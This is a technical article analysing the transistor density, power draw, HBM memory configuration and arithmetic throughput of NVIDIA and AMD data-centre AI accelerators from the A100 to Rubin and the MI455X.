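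SRAM cells barely shrank at 3 nm. The commonly quoted size of TSMC's densest SRAM cell is 0.027 square micrometres on N7 and 0.021 on both N5 and N3E. AnandTech's *TSMC* (2024) reports that TSMC's standard mixed chip is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue. If only the logic shrank between N5 and N3E, such a chip would keep 81 percent of its area, making it 1.23 times as dense instead of the advertised 1.6 times. The share of the chip taken up by memory and analogue circuits would rise from half to more than 60 percent.

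N2 is a little better. TSMC advertises N2P as 1.2 times as dense as N3E for logic and 1.15 times as dense for a whole chip. Assuming the same mix of logic and other circuits, the area of everything other than logic must have shrunk by about 9 percent.

AMD spends less on circuits that barely shrink by putting most of them on separate dies, made on an older node than its compute dies. The MI355X uses N6 for these dies and the MI455X uses N3P. Because N6 is a refinement of N7, moving from N6 to N3P also gave AMD the worthwhile SRAM shrink between 7 and 5 nm.

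The MI300X has 153 billion transistors on about 2,360 square mm of silicon, an average of 65 million per square mm, which is about the same as the A100. This average is a poor guide to the density of its N5 compute dies, because most of the silicon is on N6. AMD has not published the areas needed to calculate the MI455X's density.

Wiring also limits transistor density. In *AMD discloses how the Instinct MI355X doubled per-CU throughput* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), AMD's Ramasamy Adaikkalavan said that logic density still scales well but that "routing density is not keeping up". AMD increased the metal wiring layers on its compute dies from 15 to 17 when it moved from N5 to N3P. Wires also account for a larger share of the power at 3 nm, so AMD used machine learning to place circuits that exchange data closer together.

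### The B200's unexplained density

The B200 has 23 to 32 percent higher transistor density than the H100, depending on the B200's true die area, although both chips belong to the same node family. The change of node can explain very little of this increase. AnandTech's *TSMC Details N4X Process for HPC* lists both N4 and N4P as 6 percent denser than N5, so 4NP is probably between 0 and 6 percent denser than 4N.

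No public teardown explains the remainder. TechInsights sells two relevant studies, *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) and *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025), but their public summaries give neither a density figure nor a cause. The floorplan summary also attributes all 208 billion transistors to a single die. That would mean 260 million per square mm, far above the node's peak, so the figure must be the total for both dies.

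NVIDIA's gaming chips suggest that the H100 was unusually sparse. The RTX 5090, a Blackwell graphics card, has 92 billion transistors, according to PC Gamer. Its die is 761.56 square mm, according to Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory*, so its density is 121 million transistors per square mm. The previous gaming chip, the AD102 of 2022, has a commonly quoted 76.3 billion transistors on a 616 square mm die, or about 124 million per square mm. NVIDIA was therefore already reaching B200-like densities in this node family in the year it announced the H100. The H100 is also well below both the A100 and the B200 in the share-of-peak column.

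It is less clear why NVIDIA packed the H100's transistors so loosely. The analogue circuits that drive memory and links to other GPUs take up die area, but the B200 needs them too. XPU.pub thinks that 4NP is NVIDIA's version of N4P with extra metal layers. If wiring limited the H100's density, the extra layers would have let NVIDIA pack transistors more closely. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has published the measurements that would test it.

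Design choices can cancel out the density gain from a newer node. NVIDIA and MediaTek built the GB10, a processor for small desktop computers, with Blackwell GPU blocks on a 3 nm node. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA GB10* reports a SemiAnalysis comparison in which the GB10's arithmetic blocks were 13.5 percent larger than their 5 nm-family counterparts. The reason is unknown, but Hardwareluxx suggests that NVIDIA may have chosen a looser layout to improve yield or to reach a higher clock speed, about 2.5 GHz against 2.1 GHz for the B200.

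### Splitting the growth into area and density

The number of transistors in a package is its processor area times its density, so the growth from the A100 to the B200 splits into two factors:

208 ÷ 54.2 ≈ 3.84 = 1.94 (area) × 1.98 (density).

If the B200's dies were at the full reticle limit, area would have grown by a factor of 2.08 and density by 1.85. Either way, area and density contributed about equally to the growth from the A100 to the B200, but at different times. The H100 has 1.48 times as many transistors as the A100 on a slightly smaller die, so all of that growth came from density. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, with a factor of about 1.97 from the second die and about 1.32 from higher density.

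Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200, and its two compute dies cover roughly the same area as the B200's. Most of the increase should therefore come from higher density, but how much is uncertain because Rubin also has separate I/O dies. NVIDIA lists 336 billion "Transistors (full chip)" and two compute dies for Rubin, without stating whether the count includes the I/O dies. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a small die for the connection to the CPU and a larger one for the links to other GPUs, but does not give a transistor count for each die.

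If the 336 billion covers the whole package, 210 million per square mm is too high for the main dies. Every 16 billion transistors in the I/O dies would lower it by 10 million. The total may include the I/O dies, because Rubin's apparent density gain is 1.6 times, as much as TSMC advertises for pure logic, while a mixed chip that moved from 4NP to N3P should gain only about 1.2 times. But moving the I/O circuits out of the main dies would also raise the main dies' density, because analogue circuits hold few transistors for their size, so both effects may contribute to the apparent gain.

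Rubin's I/O dies are probably on an older node, as HWCooling infers from photographs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* cites an analyst's report that they use N5B and the compute dies use N3P. The article wrongly describes Blackwell as a single-die design, so its details deserve some caution. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* also gives N3P for Rubin.

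### Power per package

Dividing a chip's rated power by its peak number of operations per second gives a rough energy per operation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). This figure includes the energy that the memory and links use.

| Accelerator | Power (W) | Peak BF16 speed (teraFLOP/s) | Energy per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 312 | 1.28 |
| H100 | 700 | 990 | 0.71 |
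| B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 0.44 |
| GB200, per GPU | 1,200 | 2,500 | 0.48 |
| Rubin, highest setting | 2,300 | about 4,000 | about 0.58 |

From the A100 to the B200, peak BF16 speed rose by a factor of 7.2 while energy per operation fell by a factor of only 2.9, so power rose by a factor of 2.5. If 4NP matches N4P, TSMC's advertised savings over N7 would cut energy per operation by a factor of 1.8 at the same clock speed. NVIDIA raised the clock from 1.41 GHz to about 1.9 GHz, which used up some of that saving, so better circuit design must have contributed the remaining factor of at least 1.6.

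Power can rise faster than speed within one chip design. Smith lists the B100, the slowest of the three original Blackwell versions, at 7 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 700 W. Each GPU in a GB200 is 43 percent faster but draws 71 percent more power. AMD's MI355X likewise has a 9 percent higher peak clock than the MI350X and a 40 percent higher power limit. The gap in sustained speed is probably wider than 9 percent, because a chip with a low power limit has to slow down under heavy loads.

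According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA offers two software power profiles for Rubin: 2,300 W for the highest speed and 1,800 W for the best performance per watt. They estimate that the faster profile raises a rack's power draw by 20 percent but its performance by much less.

Rubin uses less energy per operation than Blackwell in FP4 but more in BF16. In FP4, its 35 petaFLOP/s at 2,300 W works out to 0.066 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.12 for the GB200. In BF16, where Chu and colleagues put the speed gain at only 1.6 times, Rubin's energy per operation is about 20 percent higher than the GB200's at full power. The same power budget also has to supply Rubin's much faster memory and links.

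Heat is harder to remove from a smaller area. The H100 draws 0.86 W per square mm of processor silicon. The B200 draws about 0.63, because NVIDIA doubled the area while raising power by 43 percent. Rubin's highest setting reaches about 1.4. To remove this heat, NVIDIA put liquid metal between the Rubin package and its water-cooled plate, and plated the lid with gold to keep the liquid metal from corroding it. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below the rated maximum, partly to get more work from each watt and partly because they cannot get enough electricity.

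## Memory per stack and stacks per package

Memory capacity grew by a factor of 4.8 from the first A100 to the B200, even faster than the transistor count. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory and sell it as finished stacks, so NVIDIA and AMD choose from much the same parts. They decide how many stacks to put in a package, how tall those stacks should be and how fast to run them.

### How a stack works

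The layers of an HBM stack are DRAM dies, the type of memory that computers use as main memory. Thousands of vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, connect the layers to a base die underneath, which passes data between them and the interposer. According to Semiconductor Digest, TechInsights took apart a B200 and found eight memory dies in each stack, with a separate controller die underneath.

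Two formulas give the memory figures of every accelerator:

capacity (GB) = stacks × layers per stack × GB per layer

bandwidth (GB/s) = stacks × data pins per stack × rate per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

A data pin is the stack's end of one data line. The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. Memory makers also give the size of a layer in gigabits (Gb), so a 24 Gb die holds 3 GB. For the first A100, the formulas give:

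5 × 8 × 1 = 40 GB

5 × 1,024 × 2.43 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,555 GB/s.

Adding layers to a stack raises its capacity but not its bandwidth, because all the layers share the same pins. This is why the B300, whose stacks have 12 layers instead of the B200's eight, has more memory but the same bandwidth. Faster or more numerous pins raise bandwidth without changing capacity, and adding a stack raises both.

### Capacity, product by product

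| Accelerator | Stacks in use | Layers per stack | GB per layer | GB per stack | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NVIDIA** | | | | | |
| A100 40 GB | 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| A100 80 GB | 5 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| H100 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| H200 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 144, sold as 141 |
| B200 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 192 |
| B300 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 288 |
| Rubin | 8 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 288 |
| **AMD** | | | | | |
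| MI100 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| MI250X | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 128 |
| MI300X | 8 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 192 |
| MI325X | 8 | unclear | unclear | 32 | 256 |
| MI355X | 8 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 288 |
| MI455X | 12 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 432 |

The layer counts for the H200 and for AMD's products before the MI355X are the commonly quoted ones. The MI325X's 256 GB comes to 32 GB for each of its eight stacks, but 12 layers of 3 GB make 36 GB. AMD first announced the product with 288 GB, which matches 36 GB per stack, so the MI325X probably leaves part of each stack unused.

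Memory capacity rose from 80 GB on the H100 to 192 GB on the B200, a factor of 2.4. The number of stacks went from five to eight (a factor of 1.6), and capacity per stack went from 16 to 24 GB (a factor of 1.5). The increase per stack came entirely from denser memory dies, since both products have eight layers per stack. The B200's second processor die accounts for only part of the increase in stack count, because the H100 has room for six stacks but uses five. Filling the sixth site would have raised the count by a factor of 1.2, and going from six stacks to eight gave the remaining factor of 1.33.

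NVIDIA's memory capacity grew 7.2-fold from the first A100 to Rubin, while AMD's grew 13.5-fold. Both companies went from 8 GB stacks to 36 GB stacks, a 4.5-fold increase, so the difference in growth comes entirely from the number of stacks. NVIDIA went from five stacks to eight, a 1.6-fold increase, and AMD went from four to twelve, a 3-fold increase.

The amount of this memory customers can use depends partly on the system around the GPU. The GH200 module pairs the H200's processor with a CPU, and *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* lists that version at the full 144 GB. NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB for its eight-GPU B300 board, or about 263 GB per GPU, compared with 278 GB per GPU in the 72-GPU rack.

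### The sixth stack in the A100 and H100

The A100 leaves one of its six stack sites unused, along with the two memory controllers that serve it. At launch, Tom's Hardware asked whether the sixth stack was a dummy, disabled or missing, and NVIDIA answered only, "We're only shipping products with five HBM2 stacks right now." A few months later, Smith (2020) wrote in *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB* that NVIDIA had fitted six 8 GB stacks and disabled one "for yield reasons".

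A spare stack improves yield considerably. If each stack, with its controllers and wiring, had an illustrative 98 percent chance of working, all six would work in only 89 percent of packages, but at least five would work in more than 99 percent. A package at this stage already contains a tested processor die and several expensive stacks, so discarding it costs far more than discarding a bare die.

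HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* describes the H100 as having five active stacks "with one dummy". A dummy is a plain block of silicon that fills the site and keeps the package mechanically even. It is much cheaper than real memory, but it cannot replace a stack that fails. If tests find a fault in one of the processor die's 12 memory controllers, the manufacturer can still use the die by putting the dummy next to that controller and real stacks everywhere else. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* instead calls the H100's sixth stack disabled, so it is not certain whether NVIDIA used a dummy or a disabled stack.

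A sixth memory stack running at the same speed would have given the H100 96 GB and about 4 TB/s instead of 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s. NVIDIA sold the 96 GB configuration in an early version of the GH200, before the H200 used the sixth site for memory in the standard module.

### Five generations of HBM

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, defines the interface width and the official rate per pin. Memory makers often sell parts faster than the standard describes, and HBM2E and HBM3E are names for such versions of HBM2 and HBM3. In the table below, the HBM2, HBM3 and HBM4 rows give the standards' limits. The HBM2E rate is the 3.2 Gb/s that Smith gives for the updated standard. The other figures in the HBM2E and HBM3E rows are what manufacturers reached, as listed by ServeTheHome.

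| Generation | Data pins per stack | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most layers | Most GB per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2 | 410 | 8 | 16 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12, later 16 | 64 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | about 1,200 | 12 | 36 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | about 2,000 | 16 | 64 |

The HBM interface stayed 1,024 bits wide for four generations, and all the extra bandwidth came from faster pins. JEDEC's HBM4 standard doubles the width and specifies a lower pin speed than HBM3E parts already reached. It also doubles the number of independent channels per stack from 16 to 32, after HBM3 had doubled it from 8. Each channel can fetch data from a different place in memory, so a processor with many blocks working on different data spends less time waiting. HBM4 is also compatible with HBM3 controllers, so a chip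 designer can build one controller that works with both.

Stack capacity has lagged well behind the standards. According to Design & Reuse, JEDEC's HBM2 update allowed 24 GB per stack, but the A100 launched with 8 GB stacks, and NVIDIA reached 24 GB only with the H200, which uses HBM3E. HBM3 allows up to 64 GB, but no accelerator in the table above has used more than 36 GB. JEDEC specifies layer sizes and stack heights years before manufacturers can make the densest combination at a good yield. Taller stacks are harder to make because they need thinner dies, and heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones.

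The next step is a stack with 16 layers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Micron has shipped samples of a 48 GB stack with 16 layers of 3 GB. Eight of these stacks would hold 384 GB, and twelve would hold 576 GB.

The second formula also works backwards. Dividing an accelerator's bandwidth by its number of pins shows how fast the memory runs:

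| Accelerator | Memory | Total data pins | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NVIDIA** | | | | |
| A100 40 GB | HBM2 | 5,120 | 2.4 | 1.56 |
| A100 80 GB | HBM2E | 5,120 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| H100 | HBM3 | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3.35 |
| H200 | HBM3E | 6,144 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| B200, B300 | HBM3E | 8,192 | about 8 | 8 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 16,384 | 9.4 | 19.2 |
| **AMD** | | | | |
| MI100 | HBM2 | 4,096 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
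| MI250X | HBM2E | 8,192 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| MI300X | HBM3 | 8,192 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| MI325X | HBM3E | 8,192 | about 6 | 6 |
| MI355X | HBM3E | 8,192 | about 8 | 8 |
| MI455X | HBM4 | 24,576 | 7.6 | 23.3 |

NVIDIA's memory bandwidth rose 12-fold from the first A100 to Rubin, the product of a 1.6-fold increase in stack count, a doubling of interface width with HBM4 and a 3.9-fold increase in pin speed. AMD's rose about 19-fold, with a 3-fold increase in stack count, the same doubling of interface width and a 3.2-fold increase in pin speed.

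Accelerators have usually run their memory below the top speed of its HBM generation. The H100 runs at 5.2 Gb/s per pin, while HBM3 allows 6.4, and the B200 runs at about 8, while HBM3E parts can reach 9.6. NVIDIA first announced 3 TB/s for the H100, or about 4.7 Gb/s per pin, and later raised the figure to 3.35 TB/s. Rubin's published bandwidth also rose several times, then fell.

### Why the stack count rises slowly

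NVIDIA increased from five memory stacks per package in 2020 to eight in 2024 and still uses eight in Rubin. AMD stayed at eight from the MI250X to the MI355X. Stacks are hard to add because each one needs space along the edge of the processor.

The circuits that drive a stack's data lines sit along the edge of the processor die, directly facing the stack. The lines are extremely thin and each carries several billion bits a second, which works well over a few millimetres but badly over longer distances. A second row of stacks behind the first would therefore have much worse connections. This means the number of stacks depends largely on how many fit along the edge of the die, and each stack is commonly quoted as about 11 mm wide.

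The long side of an A100-sized die is close to 33 mm, enough room for three stacks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GA100 Scalar Processor Specs Sheet Released* (2020) describes the A100's die in the centre of the package with stacks on either side, so there are six sites, three on each side. The two short sides could take two stacks each, but designers generally need them for the links to other GPUs and to the CPU.

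Two dies have twice the area of one but much less than twice the outer edge, because the sides where they meet carry the link between them. Two 26 by 33 mm dies joined along their long sides measure 52 by 33 mm. A 52 mm side has room for four stacks (44 mm) but not five (55 mm). NVIDIA's pictures of the B200 show this arrangement, with four stacks on each side of the pair. Joining the dies end to end would make a 66 mm side with room for six stacks, but the package would be longer and the dies would share only 26 mm of edge for the link.

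AMD seems to have accepted that drawback in the MI455X, whose two base dies each connect to six stacks. If each base die has three stacks along each long side, there would be a row of six, about 66 mm long, down each side of the package. Moving the links to other chips onto separate dies also left more of the base dies' edges free for memory.

Each additional stack also needs about 121 square mm of interposer underneath it, since a stack measures 11 by 11 mm. Not counting the gaps between parts, the A100's die and six stacks cover about 1,550 square mm, and the B200's two dies and eight stacks cover about 2,570 square mm, three times the reticle limit. The MI455X's twelve stacks take up about 1,450 square mm, nearly as much as the B200's two processor dies. NVIDIA had planned 16 stacks for Rubin Ultra, its four-die successor to Rubin, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower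 memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reports that the HBM shortage has led NVIDIA to test versions with fewer.

The length of the die edge limits the number of stacks much more than it limits bandwidth. Each stack in the first A100 delivered 311 GB/s across 11 mm of edge, and each stack in Rubin delivers 2,400 GB/s across about the same length. Most of the growth in bandwidth since 2020 has come from moving more data through the same length of edge.

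### Rubin's bandwidth target

NVIDIA has changed its published bandwidth for Rubin three times. All four figures are for eight stacks of HBM4 with 288 GB in total, so only the rate per pin changed.

| When | Bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) | Rate per pin (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.3 |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 |
| September 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 |

The first figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth, which Wccftech reported from NVIDIA's conference in March 2025, was modest. A month later, JEDEC published the HBM4 standard with a rate of up to 8 Gb/s, which would have given Rubin 16.4 TB/s.

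Competition with AMD probably explains much of the rise. AMD was planning 19.6 TB/s for the MI455X, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) describes the January increase as a move to stay ahead of that. With twelve stacks, AMD needed only 6.4 Gb/s per pin to reach its target. NVIDIA had eight stacks, so it had to ask memory makers for much faster parts than the standard required. According to TweakTown, it first asked for 9 Gb/s and then for 10 to 11.

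The memory makers had trouble meeting these requests, according to reports collected in TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). In September 2025 the market research firm TrendForce warned that NVIDIA might drop the faster memory, or reserve it for some products, if volumes fell short or costs rose too far. By January 2026, TrendForce said, NVIDIA was requesting more than 11 Gb/s and all three manufacturers had gone back to redesign their parts. An NVIDIA spokesperson said at the time that the partners remained on track. In March, SemiAnalysis estimated early shipments at nearer 20 TB/s than 22 because SK hynix and Samsung were struggling with the speed.

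TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumor* (2026) relayed an analyst's February post claiming that NVIDIA had lowered its memory speed requirement because it could not otherwise get enough supply. It also repeated reports that Micron would supply none of Rubin's HBM4. Those reports were wrong, or soon out of date, since Micron announced volume production of HBM4 for Rubin in March.

NVIDIA changed the specification between September 1 and September 11, 2026. It edited its product pages without a press release, so the change went unnoticed until late October, when IT Home's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* compared NVIDIA's current documents with copies saved in June. The new figure is consistent with the rate of 9.375 Gb/s per pin that ServerNews gives:

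8 × 2,048 × 9.375 ÷ 8 = 19,200 GB/s, or 19.2 TB/s.

Rubin's bandwidth is 13 percent lower than announced but still 2.4 times Blackwell's. Its memory runs 17 percent faster than JEDEC's official rate.

NVIDIA has given no reason for the cut, but the most likely one is supply. Stacks of the same design differ in the top speed they can sustain, and IT Home points out that a lower threshold lets more of them qualify for Rubin. A total lack of fast enough memory is less likely. Samsung began shipping HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s in February, and Micron rates its part at over 11 Gb/s, so both could make at least some stacks faster than NVIDIA's 10.7 Gb/s.

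HBM supply does not explain everything that NVIDIA changed, though. NVIDIA also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU, and NVLink does not use HBM. Processor-side factors, such as power or the difficulty of running so many fast connections at once, may have contributed to both cuts, but no public evidence settles this.

### The eight-GPU Rubin board

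The cut was larger on the HGX Rubin NVL8, a board with eight Rubin GPUs for ordinary servers. In June 2026 NVIDIA listed it with 2.3 TB of memory and 176 TB/s of bandwidth, or 288 GB and 22 TB/s per GPU. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA now lists 2 TB and 130 TB/s, or about 250 GB and 16.25 TB/s per GPU. Each GPU therefore has less memory than first listed, as well as 26 percent less bandwidth.

TechRadar suggests that each GPU may have either eight smaller stacks running at just under 8 Gb/s per pin or the usual eight stacks with one disabled, as one is in the A100.

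A disabled stack fits the numbers better. Seven stacks of 36 GB hold 252 GB, and eight such GPUs hold 2,016 GB, which rounds to the listed 2 TB. At Rubin's normal 9.375 Gb/s, seven stacks deliver 16.8 TB/s, or 134 TB/s for the eight-GPU board. NVIDIA lists 130 TB/s, but it seems to round totals to two significant figures. For example, it lists 1,400 TB/s for the 72-GPU rack, although 72 × 19.2 TB/s is 1,382 TB/s.

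Eight smaller stacks would have to hold about 32 GB each. The HBM4 standard allows such a stack, with eight layers of 4 GB, but ServeTheHome describes current HBM4 as using 3 GB layers. NVIDIA could also switch off part of each 36 GB stack and run all eight at the standard speed. The published figures do not rule this out, but it would be an odd choice while memory is in short supply.

If one stack is disabled, NVIDIA has returned to its practice with the A100, and for the same reason. A package with one bad stack or one bad pair of controllers would fail as a 288 GB product but could still be sold on the eight-GPU board. NVIDIA also reduced the board's peak FP4 training speed from 280 to 270 petaFLOP/s, which would let it use slightly weaker processor dies.

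### AMD's twelve stacks

The formulas reproduce AMD's published figures for the MI455X:

12 × 12 × 3 = 432 GB

12 × 2,048 × 7.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 23,350 GB/s, or about 23.3 TB/s.

ServeTheHome notes that the memory runs slightly slower per pin than the MI355X's, at about 7.6 Gb/s against 8. The 2.9-fold increase in bandwidth over the MI355X therefore comes entirely from tripling the number of data lines, with 1.5 times as many stacks, each twice as wide. Because 7.6 Gb/s is below JEDEC's official rate, AMD can use any HBM4 that meets the standard and did not depend on the faster parts NVIDIA had requested.

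When AMD launched its 72-GPU rack, Helios, in July 2026, it claimed 6 percent more memory bandwidth than NVIDIA's Rubin rack. After NVIDIA's change, the lead is about 19 percent per rack and 21 percent per GPU. AMD also has 50 percent more memory capacity per GPU, because it uses twelve 36 GB stacks where NVIDIA uses eight.

These are peak figures. ServeTheHome reports that at a conference in August 2026, AMD gave a measured bandwidth of 20 TB/s, 86 percent of the peak, for the MI455X running a language model in one test. AMD says the MI455X can also send the data from one memory read to several processors at once, so processors that need the same weights no longer have to fetch them separately.

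The design's disadvantage is its wiring. ServeTheHome points out that AMD has to connect about 25,000 data lines without a fault in its first CoWoS-L package. NVIDIA connects about 16,000 in Rubin. AMD accepted a harder package so that it could use ordinary memory, while NVIDIA's simpler package needed unusually fast memory. Memory makers did not, and perhaps could not, supply that speed in the quantities NVIDIA wanted, and by autumn 2026 AMD had the higher published bandwidth. A high rate of packaging failures could still limit how many MI455X accelerators AMD can deliver.

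## Where the gain in arithmetic speed came from

From the A100 to the B200, peak arithmetic speed in BF16 rose seven- or eightfold, depending on the version of the B200, while memory capacity rose 4.8-fold and transistor count 3.8-fold. Some published comparisons of these chips give much larger gains because they compare speeds in different number formats.

### Peak speed by number format

The table gives dense peak speeds in teraFLOP/s.

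| Accelerator | FP64 | FP32 | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 34 | 67 | 990 | 1,980 | – |
| B200 | 37 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| GB200, per GPU | 40 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Rubin | 33 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The FP64 and FP32 columns give the speed of the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA Cores. The other columns give the speed of the Tensor Cores. These also have a 32-bit mode called TF32, in which the A100 reaches 156 teraFLOP/s and Rubin reaches 2,000. The A100 doesn't support FP8, but it can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers (INT8).

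The B200 and B300 rows come from NVIDIA's figures for eight-GPU boards. NVIDIA lists 10 petaFLOP/s of BF16 for the GB200 superchip, which is the combined sparse speed of its two GPUs. Each GPU's dense speed is half its sparse speed, or 2.5 petaFLOP/s. The commonly quoted eightfold gain over the A100 comes from the GB200's 1,200 W GPU. The 1,000 W B200 is 7.2 times as fast as the A100.

The gain over an A100 can be anything from 4 to 64 times for this one processor:

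| What the GB200's GPU computes in | What the A100 computes in | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | FP64 | 4.1 |
| FP32 | FP32 | 4.1 |
| BF16 | BF16 | 8 |
| FP8 | BF16 | 16 |
| FP4 | BF16 | 32 |
| FP4 with sparsity | BF16 | 64 |

A developer who used BF16 on the A100 and can use FP4 on the B200 gets a 32-fold gain in arithmetic speed. The hardware is eight times faster at a fixed format, and using a quarter of the bits makes it another four times faster.

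NVIDIA's comparisons often combine gains from hardware with gains from lower-precision number formats. At the H100's launch, NVIDIA put its compute performance at about six times the A100's, the product of four gains: 22 percent more arithmetic blocks, twice the work per block, a clock about 1.3 times as fast and a doubling from the switch to FP8. Without the change of format, the gain is 3.2 times. NVIDIA also describes the B300 as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares the B300's 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with the H100's 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8. In FP8, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast.

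### More transistors, and more work from each

The eightfold gain in BF16 speed comes from 3.84 times as many transistors multiplied by 2.1 times the speed per transistor. For the 1,000 W B200, speed per transistor rose by a factor of 1.9, which can be split further using the number of blocks in use, 148 according to HPE Community.

The A100 reaches its peak with 108 blocks, each doing 2,048 operations per tick at 1.41 GHz. The same calculation for the later chips is:

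H100: 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 GHz ≈ 990 teraFLOP/s

B200: 148 × 8,192 × 1.86 GHz ≈ 2,250 teraFLOP/s

Both clock speeds can be calculated from the other figures. NVIDIA states that an H100 block does twice as much work per clock cycle as an A100 block. A B200 block must do twice as much per cycle as an H100 block, since 148 blocks working at the H100's rate per cycle would need a 3.7 GHz clock.

NVIDIA increased arithmetic speed by widening the Tensor Cores. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. A wider unit adds up more of those products per clock cycle, so software needs fewer passes to compute the same matrix.

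Wider units also need more transistors. Dividing each chip's transistor count by the number of blocks in its full design gives 0.42 billion per block for the A100, 0.56 billion for the H100 and 1.3 billion for the B200. These figures include each block's share of the caches and links. The next table uses them to split the gain.

| Source of the BF16 gain | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | A100 to B200 |
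|---|---|---|---|
| More transistors | 1.48 | 2.60 | 3.84 |
| More work per transistor per tick | 1.52 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Larger share of blocks in use | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Faster clock | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| Total | 3.2 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

All of the gain in BF16 speed per transistor came with the H100. The B200 is slightly slower per transistor than the H100 in BF16, because its blocks have 2.3 times as many transistors but do only twice the work. NVIDIA has not explained what the extra transistors do. Some of them must be for the new FP4 arithmetic, the link between the dies and the faster connections to other GPUs.

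BF16 speed per transistor has hardly changed since 2022:

| Accelerator | BF16, teraFLOP/s per billion transistors | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 6 | – | – |
| H100 | 12 | 25 | – |
| GB200, per GPU | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| GB300, per GPU | 12 | 24 | 72 |
| Rubin | 12 | 52 | 104 |

The GB300 row is for the faster version of the B300, which does 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4. NVIDIA's gains in speed per transistor since the H100 have therefore all been in FP8 and FP4.

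### Less room for 64-bit arithmetic

The H100 is 3.5 times as fast as the A100 in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations. This is a larger increase than in BF16, so the H100 does not fit the common explanation that AI speed rose because NVIDIA took space from FP64.

The shift away from FP64 hardware began with Blackwell. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but is only about 9 percent faster at FP64 arithmetic. The H100 also had dedicated hardware for multiplying FP64 matrices, which doubled its speed on that task to 67 teraFLOP/s. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell and Rubin instead multiply FP64 matrices in several passes through lower-precision units, with peaks of 150 and 200 teraFLOP/s respectively. NVIDIA says it added so little FP64 hardware because, outside matrix multiplication, many scientific programs wait for data from memory, so more arithmetic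 units would sit idle.

NVIDIA went much further with the B300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists FP64 speed falling from 40 to 1.39 teraFLOP/s and INT8 speed falling from 4.5 to 0.319 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA probably used the freed die space to increase FP4 speed. The same list shows FP8 and BF16 speeds roughly doubling, but only because it compares dense figures for the B200 with sparse ones for the B300.

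*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists FP64 units among the resources that NVIDIA now gives lower priority. The number per block fell from 32 in the A100 to fewer than eight in the B300. Rubin partly reverses the cut, reaching 33 teraFLOP/s in FP64, about the same as the H100, with more than four times as many transistors.

### Why halving the bits can double the speed

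A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits that set its scale and some mantissa bits that hold its digits. To multiply two of them, a circuit multiplies every mantissa bit of one by every mantissa bit of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication. The circuit's size therefore grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length.

BF16 stores seven mantissa bits and implies one more, so a multiplication takes 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products. NVIDIA's H100 supports two FP8 formats. The more precise one stores three mantissa bits and needs 4 × 4 = 16 products. The other stores two and needs 3 × 3 = 9, and its extra exponent bit lets it represent a wider range of magnitudes. FP4 stores one mantissa bit and needs 2 × 2 = 4.

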